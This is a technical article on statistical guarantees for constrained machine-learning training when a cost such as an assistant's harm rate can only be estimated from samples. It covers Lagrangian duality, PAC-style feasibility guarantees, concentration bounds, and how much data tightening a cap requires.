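# Statistical guarantees for constrained training when constraint costs are estimated from samples

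## Capping a harm rate that can only be sampled

Constrained learning is the branch of machine learning in which a developer trains a model to do one thing as well as possible while keeping another quantity under a set limit. That quantity may be an error gap between groups of people, the memory the model uses, or the share of its answers that do harm. Ordinary training minimizes a single loss, which falls as the model improves, and a well-developed theory explains how far good results on a sample carry over to new data. With a limit added, the developer also needs a separate guarantee for the limited quantity, which the developer can measure only on a sample.

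A developer might train an assistant to be as helpful as possible while capping its harm rate at c = 0.01. The harm rate is the probability that the model's output on a random input is harmful, so the cap allows at most 1% of answers to be harmful. The developer can't observe this rate directly and has only the measured harm rate, which is the harmful fraction of a finite sample of answers. If the true rate is 1.5%, a sample of 1,000 answers will still contain ten or fewer harmful ones about 12% of the time, and the model will appear to meet the cap.

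For its July 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests in seven languages. It counted 96.34% (± 0.16%) of responses as harmless when the model ran without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and 98.54% (± 0.14%) on its consumer service, which adds one. The measured harm rates are therefore 3.66% and 1.46%. Both exceed a 1% cap, but every prompt in that test was a harmful request, and ordinary traffic presumably contains far fewer of them. A harm rate depends on the distribution of inputs, so a cap has no meaning until the developer has chosen that distribution. The model also refused 0.09% of benign requests without the system prompt and 0.47% on the consumer service, which suggests a tradeoff between reducing harm and answering benign requests.

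### The constrained problem

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. A language model is a policy, with prompts as inputs and answers as outputs. Write θ for the parameters of a trainable model and ℓ(θ) for its true average loss, here a number between 0 and B that falls as the answers become more helpful. Write C(θ) for its expected cost, the average of some cost over random inputs and the model's random outputs. When the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the harm rate. The training problem is then

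P* = the minimum of ℓ(θ) over all trainable θ, subject to C(θ) ≤ c.

A model is feasible if its true cost C(θ) is at or below the cap c. The slack is C(θ) − c, which is positive when the model breaks the constraint. P* is the lowest loss of any feasible model.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) set up the problem in this form in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, for any number m of constraints, each with its own data distribution. The developer knows the cap, the loss and cost functions and the set of trainable models, but not the distributions. The developer therefore doesn't know ℓ(θ) or C(θ) for any θ, the optimum P*, or whether a feasible model exists. Instead, the developer has sample averages, written with a hat, such as Ĉ(θ), the average cost of model θ on n samples. With probability 1 − δ, Ĉ(θ) differs from C(θ) by at most the estimation error e(n, δ), which shrinks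 as n grows, typically in proportion to 1/√n.

An assistant can meet a cap on its average harm rate even if its harmful answers are concentrated in one topic. If 5% of prompts concern that topic and the assistant answers a fifth of them harmfully, it meets a 1% cap if none of its other answers are harmful. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) objects to constraints on averages for this reason and studies constraints that must hold on almost every input. Most of the theory, and the running case, use constraints on averages.

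Some of the sharpest results come from reinforcement learning, where the standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, a policy picks an action, which yields a reward, incurs a cost and determines the probabilities of the next state. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. An assistant that answers only once is the one-step case. The results carry over if we treat loss as negative reward and the cap as the budget.

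### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The usual way to handle a constraint is to give it a price. The Lagrangian is the loss plus the slack times a non-negative weight λ, the multiplier:

L(θ, λ) = ℓ(θ) + λ (C(θ) − c).

For a model that breaks the cap, the Lagrangian grows without limit as λ grows. For a feasible model, it reaches its maximum at λ = 0, where it equals the plain loss. So P* is the result of maximising over λ for each model and then minimising over models. The dual problem reverses the order. For each fixed λ, let d(λ) be the minimum of L(θ, λ) over all models, feasible or not, and let D* be the maximum of d(λ) over λ ≥ 0. This order is attractive because each minimisation is an unconstrained training problem, which standard tools can handle.

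The value D* can never exceed P*, a fact known as weak duality. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any λ ≥ 0 and any feasible θ, the term λ(C(θ) − c) is zero or negative, so d(λ) ≤ L(θ, λ) ≤ ℓ(θ).
2. Take the maximum over λ on the left and the minimum over feasible θ on the right: D* ≤ P*.

The difference P* − D* is the duality gap. The gap is zero (strong duality) for well-behaved convex problems, but it can be positive for neural networks. When it is zero, the best multiplier is the rate at which the best loss would fall if the developer loosened the cap slightly.

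How large that multiplier can get depends on the Slater margin κ, which is how far below the cap the safest available model can go. Suppose the safest assistant in the class refuses nearly everything and still has a harm rate of 0.2%. Then κ is 0.8 percentage points, or 0.008. Write θₛ for that model and λ* for the best multiplier. Since losses lie between 0 and B,

0 ≤ d(0) ≤ d(λ*) ≤ ℓ(θₛ) − λ*κ ≤ B − λ*κ,

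and therefore λ* ≤ B/κ. With B = 1 the multiplier is at most 125. If the safest model could reach only 0.9%, the bound would be 1,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) contains the same kind of fraction for sequential decisions: with H steps and a budget tightened by Δ, the multiplier is at most H/(κ − Δ). These sizes matter because errors in the estimated constraint enter the performance bounds multiplied by λ. A cap that the model class can barely meet is statistically expensive.

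### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

Many developers add the cost to the loss with a fixed weight w instead of capping it, and minimise ℓ(θ) + wC(θ). Up to a constant, this is the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and give a small example in which no weight works.

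Suppose the model is a single number x between 0 and π/2, with loss cos x and cost sin x, so raising x lowers the loss and raises the cost. If the cost is capped at c, between 0 and 1, the best feasible choice is x = arcsin c, where the cost equals the cap and the loss is P* = √(1 − c²). Suppose the developer instead minimises cos x + w sin x. This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is at an end. If w is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, which is over the cap. If w is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is as high as possible. At w = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of w gives x = arcsin c. The best lower bound is D* = 1 − c, so a cap of 0.5 gives P* ≈ 0.87, D* = 0.5 and a duality gap of about 0.37.

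Ramirez and colleagues show that in convex problems, a weight equal to the right multiplier does recover the constrained solution, but the developer has to find that weight, and each attempt takes a training run. In one replication, a search for a network with half its parameters removed took seven runs. The requirement also can't be read from the weight. Raising a cap from 1% to 2% is a visible decision, whereas lowering w has a similar effect and can pass for routine tuning.

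The statistical objection holds even if the developer picks a good weight. Chamon and colleagues point out that classical learning theory bounds the error in the overall objective, which is the sum of loss and penalty. With w = 2, an assistant with a loss of 0.30 and a harm rate of 1% has the same penalised sum, 0.32, as one with a loss of 0.24 and a harm rate of 4%. If a theorem guarantees only that training comes within 0.01 of the best achievable sum, either both assistants meet that guarantee or neither does. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on harm alone, and a guarantee for the cap has to bound C(θ) itself.

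Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better than a constraint when a quantity is a soft preference. They favour letting the multiplier adjust during training, as Safe RLHF does for language models. They also concede that a constraint met on the training data may not hold on new data, and the statistical question is how far it can be violated there.

### Near-optimal and near-feasible

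A useful guarantee makes two promises about the trained model, written θ̂. Near-optimality means that its true loss is close to P*. Near-feasibility means that its true cost exceeds the cap by little or nothing. Researchers combine the two in a definition modelled on the classical notion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which covers the loss alone. In the version that Chamon and colleagues use, a class of models is probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if some algorithm does the following. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every set of data distributions, it takes a sufficient number of samples (a number that depends on ε, δ and m) and returns a model θ̂ in the class for which, with probability 1 − δ,

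- |ℓ(θ̂) − P*| ≤ ε, and
- C(θ̂) ≤ c + ε for each constraint.

Suppose ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.05 for the assistant. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce an assistant with a harm rate of at most 1.2% and a loss within 0.002 of the best feasible one. The remaining 5% is the largest share of repetitions that could miss these bounds because of unlucky training samples, not the share of users or prompts that get a harmful answer. The guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the samples.

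Theorems about neural networks usually establish near-PACC learnability, a weaker version that replaces ε in the first condition with ε₀ + ε, where ε₀ is a fixed tolerance that no amount of data removes. A near-PACC result means little unless the size of ε₀ is given, because once ε₀ is as large as B, every model meets the first condition and only the guarantee about the cap remains. Chamon and colleagues let the tolerance affect only performance, but the near-PACC guarantee in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) also includes a residual error in the feasibility condition. Under that guarantee, the harm rate may stay above the cap by a fixed amount however much data the developer collects.

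The first condition uses an absolute value because P* is the best loss among feasible models, so any model that beats it must be over the cap. Boero and colleagues also use a two-sided condition, and they note that an earlier definition for constraints on single inputs had only the upper bound. In their setting, a finite sample imposes fewer constraints than the full distribution does, and training can lower the loss by violating the missing ones. The lower bound limits this reduction. The upper bound is enough for someone who only wants to know how much the cap has reduced helpfulness.

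Near-feasibility, one half of the guarantee, is easy to prove once an estimation bound holds for the trained model. If θ̂ meets the cap on the sample, then C(θ̂) ≤ Ĉ(θ̂) + e(n, δ) ≤ c + e(n, δ). *AL-CoLe* (2025), on training with a modified Lagrangian, also splits its theorem into near-feasibility and near-optimality, and proves near-feasibility by this step. Near-optimality is harder to prove because sampling moves the boundary between feasible and infeasible models, so the best feasible model may exceed the cap on the sample.

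Chamon and colleagues construct a case in which solving the sampled problem returns the worse of two feasible models with probability one, at every sample size. The models have true losses of 1/16 and 1/8. The two sampled constraints contain the same averaged noise term with opposite signs, so one of them excludes the better model unless the average is exactly zero, which has probability zero. Both models meet the first cap exactly, so the Slater margin is zero. The theorem that Chamon and colleagues go on to prove excludes such cases by assuming a positive margin.

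### Four sources of error

The sampling error e(n, δ), defined earlier, affects both guarantees. In the main theorem of Chamon and colleagues, the excess over the cap is at most this error, and the performance bound includes the same error multiplied by one plus the size of the multipliers.

The model class also introduces error. The dual approach works well when mixtures of models are available, but a neural network can only approximate them. The parametrisation gap ν measures the error in this approximation and limits the size of the duality gap. A richer class has a smaller ν but needs more samples to reach the same e(n, δ), so a developer with little data cannot solve the problem simply by training a larger model.

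Optimisation error comes from the training run. The theorem describes a model at an exact solution of the sampled dual problem, but there is no general proof that gradient descent on a nonconvex loss reaches such a solution. A further difficulty is that the model training produces may not be the one the theorem describes.

Measurement error comes from the labels. A person or an automated judge has to decide which answers are harmful, and the cap applies to whatever that judge counts as harm. The judge is often a cost model, a learned function that scores how harmful an output is. Anthropic notes that the rates it gives for earlier Claude models differ from those in previous system cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. The same model can therefore have two measured harm rates without any change in its behaviour. More samples shrink e(n, δ) but do not reduce measurement error.

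## Sampling error and the choice among many models

### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer has a finished assistant and draws n prompts at random, none of which played any part in its training. Each answer then has probability C(θ) of being harmful, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

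C(θ) ≤ Ĉ(θ) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The square root is the simplest form of e(n, δ). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and n = 1,000, it is 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who measures a harm rate of 1% can claim only that the true rate is at most 4.9%. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance. A harm rate has that variance only at 50%. At 1% the variance is about 25 times smaller, and the exact binomial bound is tighter because it accounts for this. The bound is the highest true rate at which the probability of seeing at most the observed number of harmful answers is still δ. With δ = 0.05, ten harmful answers in 1,000 give a bound of 1.7%. If none of the n answers is harmful, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. Certifying a rate below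 1% therefore takes 299 answers with no harm among them, and certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 and about 1.5 million answers, respectively.

Few assistants will produce no harmful answers in testing, and the required sample size rises steeply as the measured rate of harmful answers nears the cap. With a sample of 1,000 answers, the developer can certify the 1% cap only if at most four are harmful. At a measured rate of 0.8%, certification requires about 7,000 answers.

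These figures count prompts, and extra answers to the same prompt reduce the error less than new prompts do. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the error due to sampling prompts from the error due to sampling the model's answers. With n prompts and k answers to each, the first shrinks like 1/√n and the second like 1/√(nk), so ten answers to each of 100 prompts leave more error than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts.

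### Choosing a model on the same sample

During training, the developer uses the data to choose the model, so the assumption that it was fixed in advance fails. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate assistants on the same 200 prompts, and all have a true harm rate of 2%, twice the cap. Each has a 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, chance of showing no harm, so on average about 18 of them will. If the developer keeps any one of these and applies the bound for a fixed model, they will claim with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 1.5%, when the true rate is 2%.

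The average of 18 doesn't depend on whether the assistants fail on different prompts. Overlap in their failures changes only how the lucky results cluster. If all 1,000 assistants failed on the same prompts, either all of them would pass or none would.

The simplest correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of K statements fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. If the developer tests each candidate at level δ/K, all K bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, including the bound for whichever candidate the developer chooses. Hoeffding's error becomes √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)). In the example, 200 harmless answers from one of 1,000 candidates now support only the true claim that its harm rate is at most 4.8%.

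| Candidates K | Harmless answers needed to certify 1% | Harmless answers needed to certify 0.1% | Hoeffding error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 986 | 9,899 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 16,803 | 9.2 points |

The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of K, the number of models compared, so comparing a few hundred checkpoints (saved versions of a model from one training run) is practical. The bound is pessimistic for checkpoints because two that agree on nearly every prompt still count as separate candidates.

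### From a list to a whole class

The parameters of a neural network range over a continuum, so K is infinite and the union bound can't be applied directly. Uniform convergence is used instead. It guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the measured and true costs differ by at most e(n, δ) for every model in the class at once. Boero and colleagues explain why a weaker guarantee may not be enough. The measured cost of any one model converges to its true cost, but in every sample some models have measured costs far from their true costs, and a rule that minimises over the sample may select one of them.

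One way to prove uniform convergence is to count what the models do on the data rather than the models themselves. On n prompts there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of harmful and harmless answers, however many models there are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the largest number of prompts on which the class can produce every possible pattern. Beyond d prompts the number of patterns grows only polynomially, roughly like nᵈ, and a union bound over patterns works again. Chamon and colleagues use the version

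e(n, δ) = B √( [1 + ln(4(2n)ᵈ/δ)] / n ).

With B = 1 and d = 10, a very small VC dimension, the error is about 29 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 1.2 points at n = 1,000,000.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Give each sampled prompt a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the class pick the model whose costs line up best with the signs:

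Rₙ = the average, over samples and signs, of the maximum over θ of (1/n) Σ σᵢ costᵢ(θ).

For costs between 0 and 1, uniform convergence then holds with e(n, δ) = 2Rₙ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With a single model, the signs average out, so Rₙ is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. If the class can produce any pattern of harm, it contains a model that causes harm exactly where the sign is +1, which is half the prompts on average. Rₙ is then 1/2, so e(n, δ) is at least 1, or 100 percentage points. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of prompts, so it can give a much tighter bound when real prompts are easier than the worst case.

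### What the bounds are worth for large networks

A computer stores a network in finitely many bits, so a crude union bound over all possible models is available. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion models. Certifying that a model chosen on the same data meets a 1% cap on harmful answers would require about 1.1 trillion sampled answers, none of them harmful.

Cleverer counting doesn't improve the bounds much. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by dividing the parameter space into regions where the output is a polynomial in the parameters and counting the sign patterns those polynomials can produce. The number of parameters appears as an exponent in that count, so the resulting bound on the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to that number. *A Theory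 of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform-convergence bounds in general as vacuous at practical scale, whether they use VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or the size of the weights. A vacuous bound, such as a harm rate of at most 100%, could be stated without any data.

Tighter mathematics may not remove the difficulty. According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that any uniform bound over a set of models fixed before the data arrive must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. The same reasoning applies to a cap. Some setting of a billion parameters presumably answers the sampled prompts safely and nearly every other prompt harmfully, and a uniform bound has to cover that setting even if no training run would ever find it.

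The error bound can remain large even when the weights are fixed and only a system prompt is chosen. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length. For 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound gives an error of 33 percentage points at n = 1,000.

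A better approach is to divide δ unequally. Before seeing any data, the developer gives each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and tests it at level δP(h). The term ln K then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for candidates the developer thought likely from the start. If the weights favour short descriptions, the error depends on the number of bits needed to write down the chosen model, and the search that found it adds nothing to the error.

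Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to models with billions of parameters that they train by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They describe only the change from the pretrained model, and they compress that change until it has very few trainable numbers, in the extreme case one. With enough answers per prompt, their error term is close to

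√( [b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)] / (2n) ),

where b is the length of the compressed change in bits. The compressed models keep 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and the guaranteed accuracy lies within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. For a claim about accuracy that is a real achievement. For a 1% cap on harm it is far too coarse. If we count a harmless answer as a success, the same formula with a change of only 100 bits and 10,000 prompts leaves an error of 6.4 points. Getting it down to one point takes about 411,000 prompts.

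*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of internal features that a model activates, which is on the order of ten thousand. For GPT-2 Small, 200,000 calibration samples guarantee a loss of at most 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37 bits. With 32,000 samples, the guaranteed bound is 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

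In theorems about constrained training, the term e(n, δ) reliably shows how the error scales with the amount of data and the size of the model class, but it rarely gives a usable number for a large language model. A usable number comes from testing the trained model on prompts held out of training, where the error calculation for a fixed model applies.

### Minimising the loss under the measured cap

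Now let the developer do the obvious thing: among all models whose measured cost is at or below the cap, choose the one with the lowest measured loss. This rule is empirical constrained risk minimisation (ECRM). Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, state in their Theorem 1 that it works whenever ordinary learning does. For bounded losses and a class of finite VC dimension d, any solution of the sampled problem is meant to be near-optimal and near-feasible once each distribution supplies

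n ≥ A (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

samples, where A is an absolute constant. Unconstrained learning needs the same order, and Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that requirements do not make a learning problem harder. For d = 10, ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.2 million samples times A.

The feasibility half is sound, by the short argument from uniform convergence given earlier. For near-optimality, the proof says only that the result follows immediately from uniform convergence. In unconstrained learning it does. Write θ* for the best model, θ̂ for the chosen one and e for the error. Then

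ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ̂(θ̂) + e ≤ ℓ̂(θ*) + e ≤ ℓ(θ*) + 2e.

The middle step relies on θ̂ having the lowest measured loss of all the models the rule could have chosen. Under a constraint, the step also requires θ* to be one of those models, so its measured cost must be at most c. The proof does not establish this, because uniform convergence guarantees only that the measured cost of θ* is at most c + e.

The gap matters most when the best feasible model's harm rate is exactly at the cap. Suppose there are only two assistants, one with a loss of 0.24 and a true harm rate of exactly 1%, the other with a loss of 0.30 and a rate of 0.2%. On 1,000 prompts, the better assistant gives more than ten harmful answers 42% of the time, and the rule then rejects it. More data raise the probability of rejection slightly, toward a limit of 50%. If the better assistant's true rate were 0.9%, the probability would be 29%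 at 1,000 prompts, 13% at 10,000 and below 0.1% at 100,000. The required sample size depends on the distance between the best model's rate and the cap, which the developer doesn't know.

### A rule that is wrong at every sample size

In the two-model counterexample mentioned earlier, from the later paper by Chamon and colleagues, this failure is nearly certain rather than just frequent. Each model is a pair of numbers θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and the class contains only (1, 1) and (1, 0). The loss is the average of |θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂| over random inputs x. Half the inputs are (τ, −τ) and half are (0, α), with τ uniform between −1/2 and 1/2 and α uniform between 0 and 1/4.

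- The model (1, 1) outputs 0 on the first kind of input and α on the second. The mean of α is 1/8, so the loss is ½ · 1/8 = 1/16.
- The model (1, 0) outputs τ on the first kind and 0 on the second. The mean of |τ| is 1/4, so the loss is ½ · 1/4 = 1/8.

The two constraints require the average of −θ₁ + τθ₂ to be at most −1 and the average of θ₂ − τθ₁ to be at most 1. Since τ averages to zero, these reduce to θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. Both models are feasible, and the right answer is (1, 1), with P* = 1/16.

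On a sample, the average of τ is a number t that is almost never exactly zero. The constraints become θ₁ ≥ 1 + tθ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + tθ₁. For the model (1, 1), the first requires t ≤ 0 and the second requires t ≥ 0, so (1, 1) violates one of them unless t = 0. The model (1, 0) satisfies both for every possible t. The rule therefore returns (1, 0), with an excess loss of 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16.

Two printed constants in the example are wrong, though neither error affects the conclusion. The paper gives the fixed tolerance ε₀ that the rule would need as 3/8, but the calculation above gives 1/16. The paper also states that the probability that ordinary, unconstrained minimisation succeeds tends to 0 as the sample grows, but it must tend to 1 for the argument to work.

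The two papers cannot both be right about ECRM. A class of two models has a VC dimension of at most 1 and the losses are bounded, so the example meets the conditions of the 2020 theorem. With ε = 1/32, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 3/32 with high probability once n is large enough, but ECRM's loss is 4/32 every time. The later paper changes the definition to also rule out a loss far below P*, but this doesn't reconcile the results. Both definitions require that the loss not exceed P* by more than ε, and ECRM violates that requirement.

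The example uses the same draws of τ in both constraints, but the rule would still fail with probability at least 3/4 if each constraint had its own sample, however large. The model (1, 1) would then remain feasible only when the first average is at or below zero and the second is at or above it, which happens a quarter of the time.

The error is the claim that ECRM is the right learner. Under the one-sided 2020 definition, a rule that slightly loosens the cap on the sampled constraint cost would keep the best model among the candidates, so the broader claim that learnable classes stay learnable under constraints can still hold. That broader claim is less certain under the two-sided definition, because a loosened cap may admit a model that slightly violates the constraint and has a much lower loss.

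The Slater margin in the example is zero, but the same failure can occur with a positive margin. The pair of assistants above has a margof 0.8 percentage points, and the rule still rejects the better one almost half the time. That class has no model between the two. If it also contained one with 0.95% harm and a loss barely above 0.24, little would be lost when the sample excluded the best model. This is why the later theorem of Chamon and colleagues needs a small parametrisation gap ν as well as a positive margin. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) identifies the same sensitivity to constraints as the main difference between constrained and unconstrained error bounds. Its bound for equality constraints includes the distance between the feasible set and a slightly relaxed version of it, which can be unbounded when a small relaxation changes the set radically.

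The usual definition of PACC learnability requires one sample size that suffices for every distribution. The theorems in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* assume a Slater margin, which is a property of the distribution, so the sample size they give also depends on the distribution. The paper therefore uses a weaker definition, in which the algorithm must succeed for every distribution but may need more data for some than for others. A developer who doesn't know the margin cannot compute in advance how much data is enough.

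### Rare groups and rare harms

Each constraint has its own sample, and the samples are often smallest for the constraints people care about most. Chamon and colleagues note that a constraint on a subgroup can have a far smaller sample than the loss, which is critical for minorities in the data. If a developer wants a 1% cap to hold for prompts in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, the 299 harmless answers must all be to prompts in that language, and collecting those prompts takes about 29,900 draws from ordinary traffic. A 0.1% cap takes about 300,000 draws. If there are 100 such groups and all the caps must hold together at 95% confidence, the union bound raises the requirement for a 1% cap from 299 to 757 prompts per group.

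The developer can shorten this by sampling the language directly, because a constraint may use any distribution for which prompts are available. That works when the group has a label, but a rare harm usually has none, so the developer has to wait for it to turn up. The relative standard error of a measured rate is about one over the square root of the number of harmful answers in the sample. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% (one standard error) therefore takes about 100 harmful answers, which requires about a million prompts. Searching for prompts that elicit the harm produces examples faster, but it changes the distribution and therefore the rate.

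In the limiting case, where constraints must hold on almost every input, uniform convergence no longer guarantees any particular speed of learning. Boero and colleagues give each input its own multiplier, which is the sensitivity of the best loss to that input's constraint, divided by the probability of sampling the input. Their bound on the error in the dual optimum includes the constraint's sampling error times the largest multiplier. For example, if a topic makes up 0.1% of prompts and has a sensitivity of 0.5, its multiplier is 500.

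In their example, the model is a single number θ, the loss is (θ − 1)², and θ must not exceed x for almost every input x between 0 and 1. Inputs can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the true solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. When the constraint is enforced only on a sample, the solution is the smallest x in that sample. If the inputs are uniform, the smallest of 1,000 samples is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. If small inputs are extremely rare, with the probability of an input below x about e^(−1/x) near zero, this bound is 0.17 with 1,000 samples and still 0.08 with a million.

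## The safety margin and what it costs

Noise in the measured cost can exclude the best feasible model or admit an infeasible one. Training with a higher cap protects against the first error, and a lower cap protects against the second.

### Loosening and tightening

Suppose uniform convergence holds with error e, short for e(n, δ), and the developer trains against a sampled cap of c + e instead of c. The best feasible model θ* is then always a candidate, because

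Ĉ(θ*) ≤ C(θ*) + e ≤ c + e.

This supplies the step missing from the 2020 proof, and the chosen model's loss is within 2e of P* if the measured loss has the same error. In exchange, the model's true cost may be over the cap:

C(θ̂) ≤ Ĉ(θ̂) + e ≤ c + 2e.

A guarantee that allows a small excess of this kind is called relaxed feasibility. In the earlier example of two assistants, if the developer raises the limit from 10 to 15 harmful answers in 1,000, the better assistant passes 95% of the time instead of 58%. But an assistant with a true rate of 2% passes about 15% of the time, up from 1%.

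Strict feasibility allows no excess. To get it, the developer trains against a tightened cap c − Δ, with Δ at least as large as e:

C(θ̂) ≤ Ĉ(θ̂) + e ≤ c − Δ + e ≤ c.

With the safety margin, the output is feasible whenever the error bound holds, but the margin may exclude the best feasible model. To certify a 1% cap, the developer allows at most four harmful answers in 1,000, and the better assistant meets that limit about 3% of the time. The developer therefore almost always ends up with either the safer assistant, whose loss is 0.30 rather than the better assistant's 0.24, or no assistant at all.

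### The price of tightening

How much performance a tightened cap costs depends on what lies between the best model and the safest one. Suppose the developer can mix the two: for each prompt, a random draw selects the safest model θₛ with probability w and the best feasible model θ* otherwise. The safest model's cost is c − κ, where κ is the Slater margin. Set w = Δ/κ, which requires Δ ≤ κ. Then:

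1. The mixture's cost is at most (1 − w)c + w(c − κ) = c − wκ = c − Δ, so it meets the tightened cap.
2. The mixture's loss is P* + w(ℓ(θₛ) − P*), which is at most P* + BΔ/κ for losses between 0 and B.

The best model under the tightened cap does at least as well as this mixture, so tightening by Δ costs at most BΔ/κ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses the same argument for total reward over H steps, with H in place of B. To keep the price below ε, the developer needs Δ to be about εκ/B. Since Δ also has to cover the sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality gives

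n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²) = B² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²κ²).

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the required sample size. With B = 1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires about 60,000 samples, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 6 million.

A low cap on a harm rate always means a small margin. A harm rate can't be negative, so κ can't exceed c, and a 1% cap leaves a margin of at most 0.01 even if some model never does harm. Bernstein's inequality lowers the requirement by using the actual variance v of the cost, which is about 0.0099 at a rate of 1%. It gives

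n = 2 ln(1/δ) (v + Δ/3) / Δ².

This cuts the 6 million samples to about 240,000. The sample sizes in the table were calculated from the two inequalities, not taken from published results. They cover the error for one model, fixed in advance, whose harm rate is close to the cap.

| Cap c | Margin κ | Tightening Δ | n by Hoeffding | n by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 points | 60,000 | 22,000 |
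| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 points | 6 million | 240,000 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.04 points | 9.4 million | 376,000 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.005 points | 599 million | 24 million |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.005 points | 599 million | 2.4 million |

When the safest model does no harm at all, κ equals c and the Bernstein figure grows only in proportion to 1/c, so the sample must contain about 2,400 harmful answers whether the cap is 1% or 0.1%. The figure in the fourth row is much larger because the safest available model still does harm 0.9% of the time.

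Actual training needs more samples than the table suggests. The mixture has to meet the tightened cap on the sample, where noise can also raise its estimated cost, so its true cost should be about c − 2Δ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) also has this factor of two, though it arises differently. The loss in reward in its proof is 2Δλ*, where Δ is the tightening and λ* is the best multiplier. To offset the doubling, the developer must halve Δ, which raises the number of samples from 240,000 to about 960,000. If the developer also picks the model from 1,000 candidates, the union bound raises it to about 3.2 million.

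However, B is a pessimistic estimate of the difference in loss between the safest model and the best one. For the two assistants, that difference is 0.06. Tightening by 0.04 points means using the safer assistant for 5% of prompts, which raises the average loss by 0.003 rather than the 0.05 implied by B. Loss therefore rises by 0.06/0.008 = 7.5 units per unit reduction in harm rate, far below the bound of 125 on the multiplier. But if the safest available model refuses nearly everything, the difference may be close to B, so a developer can reduce the number of samples needed by first building a safe model that is also reasonably helpful.

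All of this assumes that the developer deploys the mixture itself, with a random draw for each prompt, rather than a single network that approximates it.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility in sequential problems

In CMDPs, mixing policies is always possible, and theorists have worked out almost exactly how many extra samples strictness requires. Vaswani and colleagues study a CMDP with S states, A actions and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which replaces B. The margin κ is also measured on the discounted total. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has a generative model, a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action the learner chooses.

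Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated problem with a shifted constraint. It returns a mixture of the policies it computes along the way. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility, where both the loss of reward and the excess over the cap may be as large as ε, and
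- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²κ²) for strict feasibility, where the loss of reward may be ε but the excess must be zero.

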